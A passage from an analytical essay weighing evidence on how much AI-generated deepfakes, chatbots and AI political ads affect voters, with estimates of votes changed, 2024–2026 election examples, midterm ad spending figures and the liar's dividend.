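Better fakes would matter little, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see them. Forgers have also had Photoshop for decades, and AI can help honest journalists too. Someone who reads 100 reliable articles for every two false ones will read one more reliable article if reliable news becomes 1 per cent more appealing. False news would have to become 50 per cent more appealing for the same person to read one more false article. Simon and colleagues estimate that the appeal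 of false news would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to gain the same number of extra readings.

On personalisation, they point out that a language model doesn't improve the systems that deliver a message to a particular person. Reaching people remains the expensive part, and political advertising has small effects whether or not it is tailored.

This evidence all concerns wealthy democracies with competitive media, and Simon and colleagues accept that the effects could be larger elsewhere. In a country where most people rely on forwarded messages and few newspapers survive, the ratio of reliable to false news could be much lower than 20 to 1.

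In 2025, after a year of elections in which few of the predicted effects had appeared, Simon and Altay again argued that there was more alarm than the evidence supported. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, covers elections and newer worries, such as people getting information from chatbots or forming attachments to them.

Other researchers think this argument underrates misinformation. Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, point to the damage from the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. A low average can hide this kind of harm, because a few thousand convinced people are enough for a riot. But their paper is about misinformation in general and doesn't establish how much AI adds, and the stolen-election claim spread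 without AI.

Schroeder and colleagues' warning about AI swarms is a more direct challenge, because large numbers of fake accounts posing as neighbours could change the minds of people who weren't looking for false stories. But we don't yet know how large that effect is.

Of the claims made in 2023, the one about personalisation has held up best, since tailoring added less than half a point in the largest experiment. The claim that persuasion is difficult looks weaker, at least for conversations, because models have moved people by 8 to 13 points and beaten expert human persuaders. Those experiments paid people to take part, however, so they don't test the claim that attention is scarce. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with people to mislead them, calling it entirely speculative, but this is now technically easy.

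The premise about supply seems to me sound for familiar stories and doubtful for sudden events.

When a flood hits a remote valley, millions of people want pictures but few real ones exist, so AI-generated videos meet the demand. The AI content about Nepal and Tibet in EDMO's top five fits this pattern.

Chatbots also weaken the premise about demand, because someone who asks one about a candidate wants the truth and may get a falsehood, as happened with the accusation against Talarico. So far this seems uncommon. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an audit in which chatbots answered most questions about when, where and how to vote correctly 92 to 95 per cent of the time, but were less accurate in Spanish. AI summaries above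 search results reach more people. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about two in five voters had received election details from one.

### From a view to a vote

A false story changes a vote only if a voter sees it, pays attention, is open to changing their mind, and still feels the effect on election day. The expected number of changed votes is

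V = N × a × o × e

where N is the number of voters reached, a is the share who take in the message, o is the share of those who could still change their vote, and e is the share of those who do change it and stick to the change until they vote.

The fake video about Talarico drew more than 850,000 viewers in a day. Suppose 400,000 of them were Texas voters, half of those voters took in the accusation, 5 per cent of that half were open to changing their vote, and 4 per cent of that group switched and did not switch back. The video would then have changed 400 votes (V = 400,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.04). These shares are all assumptions, so the next table varies them one at a time.

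| Term | Low | Middle | High | Votes changed, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached (N) | 100,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 100 to 800 |
| Share who take it in (a) | 25% | 50% | 80% | 200 to 640 |
| Share open to change (o) | 2% | 5% | 10% | 160 to 800 |
| Lasting effect (e) | 0.5% | 4% | 10% | 50 to 1,000 |

Doubling any term in the formula doubles the result, but the lasting effect matters most here because it is the least certain, with a high value twenty times its low value. The video changes two or three votes if every term is at its low value and 6,400 if every term is at its high value.

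Persuasion experiments can't directly supply the missing number, because they pay participants for their attention, which puts *a* close to 1, and usually measure agreement on a scale rather than votes. Someone whose support for a candidate drops from 80 to 70 on such a scale will most likely still vote for that candidate.

A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who stays at home changes it by one. A crude fake can also backfire if it makes people angry with whoever they think is behind it.

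AI's added effect is smaller still. A paid actor could have made the same accusation on camera, so the added effect would include only the extra viewers or extra conviction that came from using AI. In most covert campaigns, N is the first term to be too small, as with the accounts that got a few hundred views a post, though a campaign with an advertising budget can pay to increase it.

### Elections in 2024 and 2025

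PolitiFact reports that before the 2024 American election, sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and a federal agency published a toolkit for election officials. After the vote, PolitiFact concluded that this had not been the AI election. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded much the same that December in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which covered cases from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

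Some harmless uses of AI came from presidential candidates. Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. each offered voters a chatbot version of himself, according to the Social Science Research Council. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, and Kennedy's came back using another company's model.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake of a television news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly won by a very large margin, which shows only that any effect the video had was too small to change the result. In a close race, a false report of withdrawal could be more dangerous than a false accusation, because supporters who believe it have no reason to vote, even if their opinion of the candidate hasn't changed.

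The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* reports that three Republican-endorsed men running for school board near Columbus, Ohio, published AI clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. The men lost, and people disagreed over whether the clips were deception or a joke.

### The midterms of 2026

In 2026 American campaigns began to use AI openly and on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. The table shows its counts for the next cycle, taken from its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

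| Count published | AI ads found | Spending | Average per ad | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | $0.61 million | 70% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | $0.49 million | 80% |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | $0.62 million | 81% |

The group finds these ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own coders. It stresses that its totals are too low, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and skilful use of AI may leave no trace. Some of the growth may also come from a wider search, since the coders were watching for deepfakes in May and for other AI visuals too by September. But this can't explain most of the rise from $50,000 to $137 million.

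AI ads were a small part of the campaign. As of May, they accounted for about 1 per cent of the nearly $2 billion spent, if the two figures cover the same contests. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone, according to figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). That is more than three times the AI ad spending the group had traced in the whole cycle.

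The $137 million includes ads in which AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake, so it doesn't measure disinformation either. It also includes an ad for Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent in Texas, that showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Another ad showed Governor Kathy Hochul of New York telling Mayor Zohran Mamdani "don't say affordable". Hochul never said it and the ad carried no disclaimer, according to Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*. More than 70 per cent of the 220 ads had no disclaimer.

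Unlike with covert operations, voters can usually find out who paid for these campaigns. The campaigns can also buy an audience instead of building one. At an assumed $30 per thousand views, $137 million buys about 4.6 billion views, or roughly 17 for every American adult, though in practice most went to a few contested states. The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines had to persuade editors to publish their articles, and placed fewer than a hundred. On reach alone, a false scene in a domestic campaign's ad is the larger problem, and bans on hidden foreign accounts don't address it.

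Domestic politicians can also use AI covertly. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party turned out to be running a Facebook page with AI-generated images of a rival, Frans Timmermans, and Wilders apologised.

In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that after heavy losses up and down the ballot, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won in Texas.

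Those results are weak evidence that the ads failed. Republicans and their allies accounted for 88 per cent of spending on AI advertising, in a year when their party did badly overall. If the ads had raised a candidate's vote by half a point while the national mood lowered it by four, the candidate would still have lost ground. The ads may equally have lost votes. Comparing Republicans who used AI ads with similar Republicans who didn't would help, but it would measure the effect of the whole ad, not what AI added to it.

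The results rule out a very large effect. They also fit a suggestion, which FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* labels as speculation, that such videos mainly please a candidate's existing online supporters. That could bring in donations and followers, which can make a video worth making even if it wins no votes.

### Trust and the dismissal of real evidence

AI content can affect people without fooling them. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor notes that an ad's emotional impact can persist even when voters recognise the ad as synthetic. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg he worries about voters who respond to uncertainty by believing nothing. Bode and Groome describe survey results in which election officials express a similar concern about trust in the voting process.

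The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios that bad actors who dismiss real material as deepfakes are a bigger danger than fakes that deceive people. Researchers call the benefit these actors gain the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake, although thousands of people had been there and other cameras had recorded the crowd.

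Simon and colleagues doubt that dismissing real evidence as fake depends much on AI. Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before good AI generators existed, and they expect partisanship and prior trust in the speaker to decide whether a denial works. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend*. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when people had seen it on video. The researchers ran those experiments before convincing video generators were widely available, so denials may now work against video too if people have come to trust it less.

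Warnings about fakes can do some of the same damage. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research linking the belief that disinformation is widespread to lower satisfaction with democracy. A general warning may also make people worse judges overall, even when it helps them reject fakes. Suppose 95 of every 100 photographs people see are real, and they believe 80 per cent of the real ones and 30 per cent of the fakes. They judge 79.5 in 100 correctly. Suppose a campaign then tells them to trust nothing, and they believe 60 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the fakes. For every 100 photographs, they now reject one more fake but also 19 more real ones, so they judge only 61.5 correctly.
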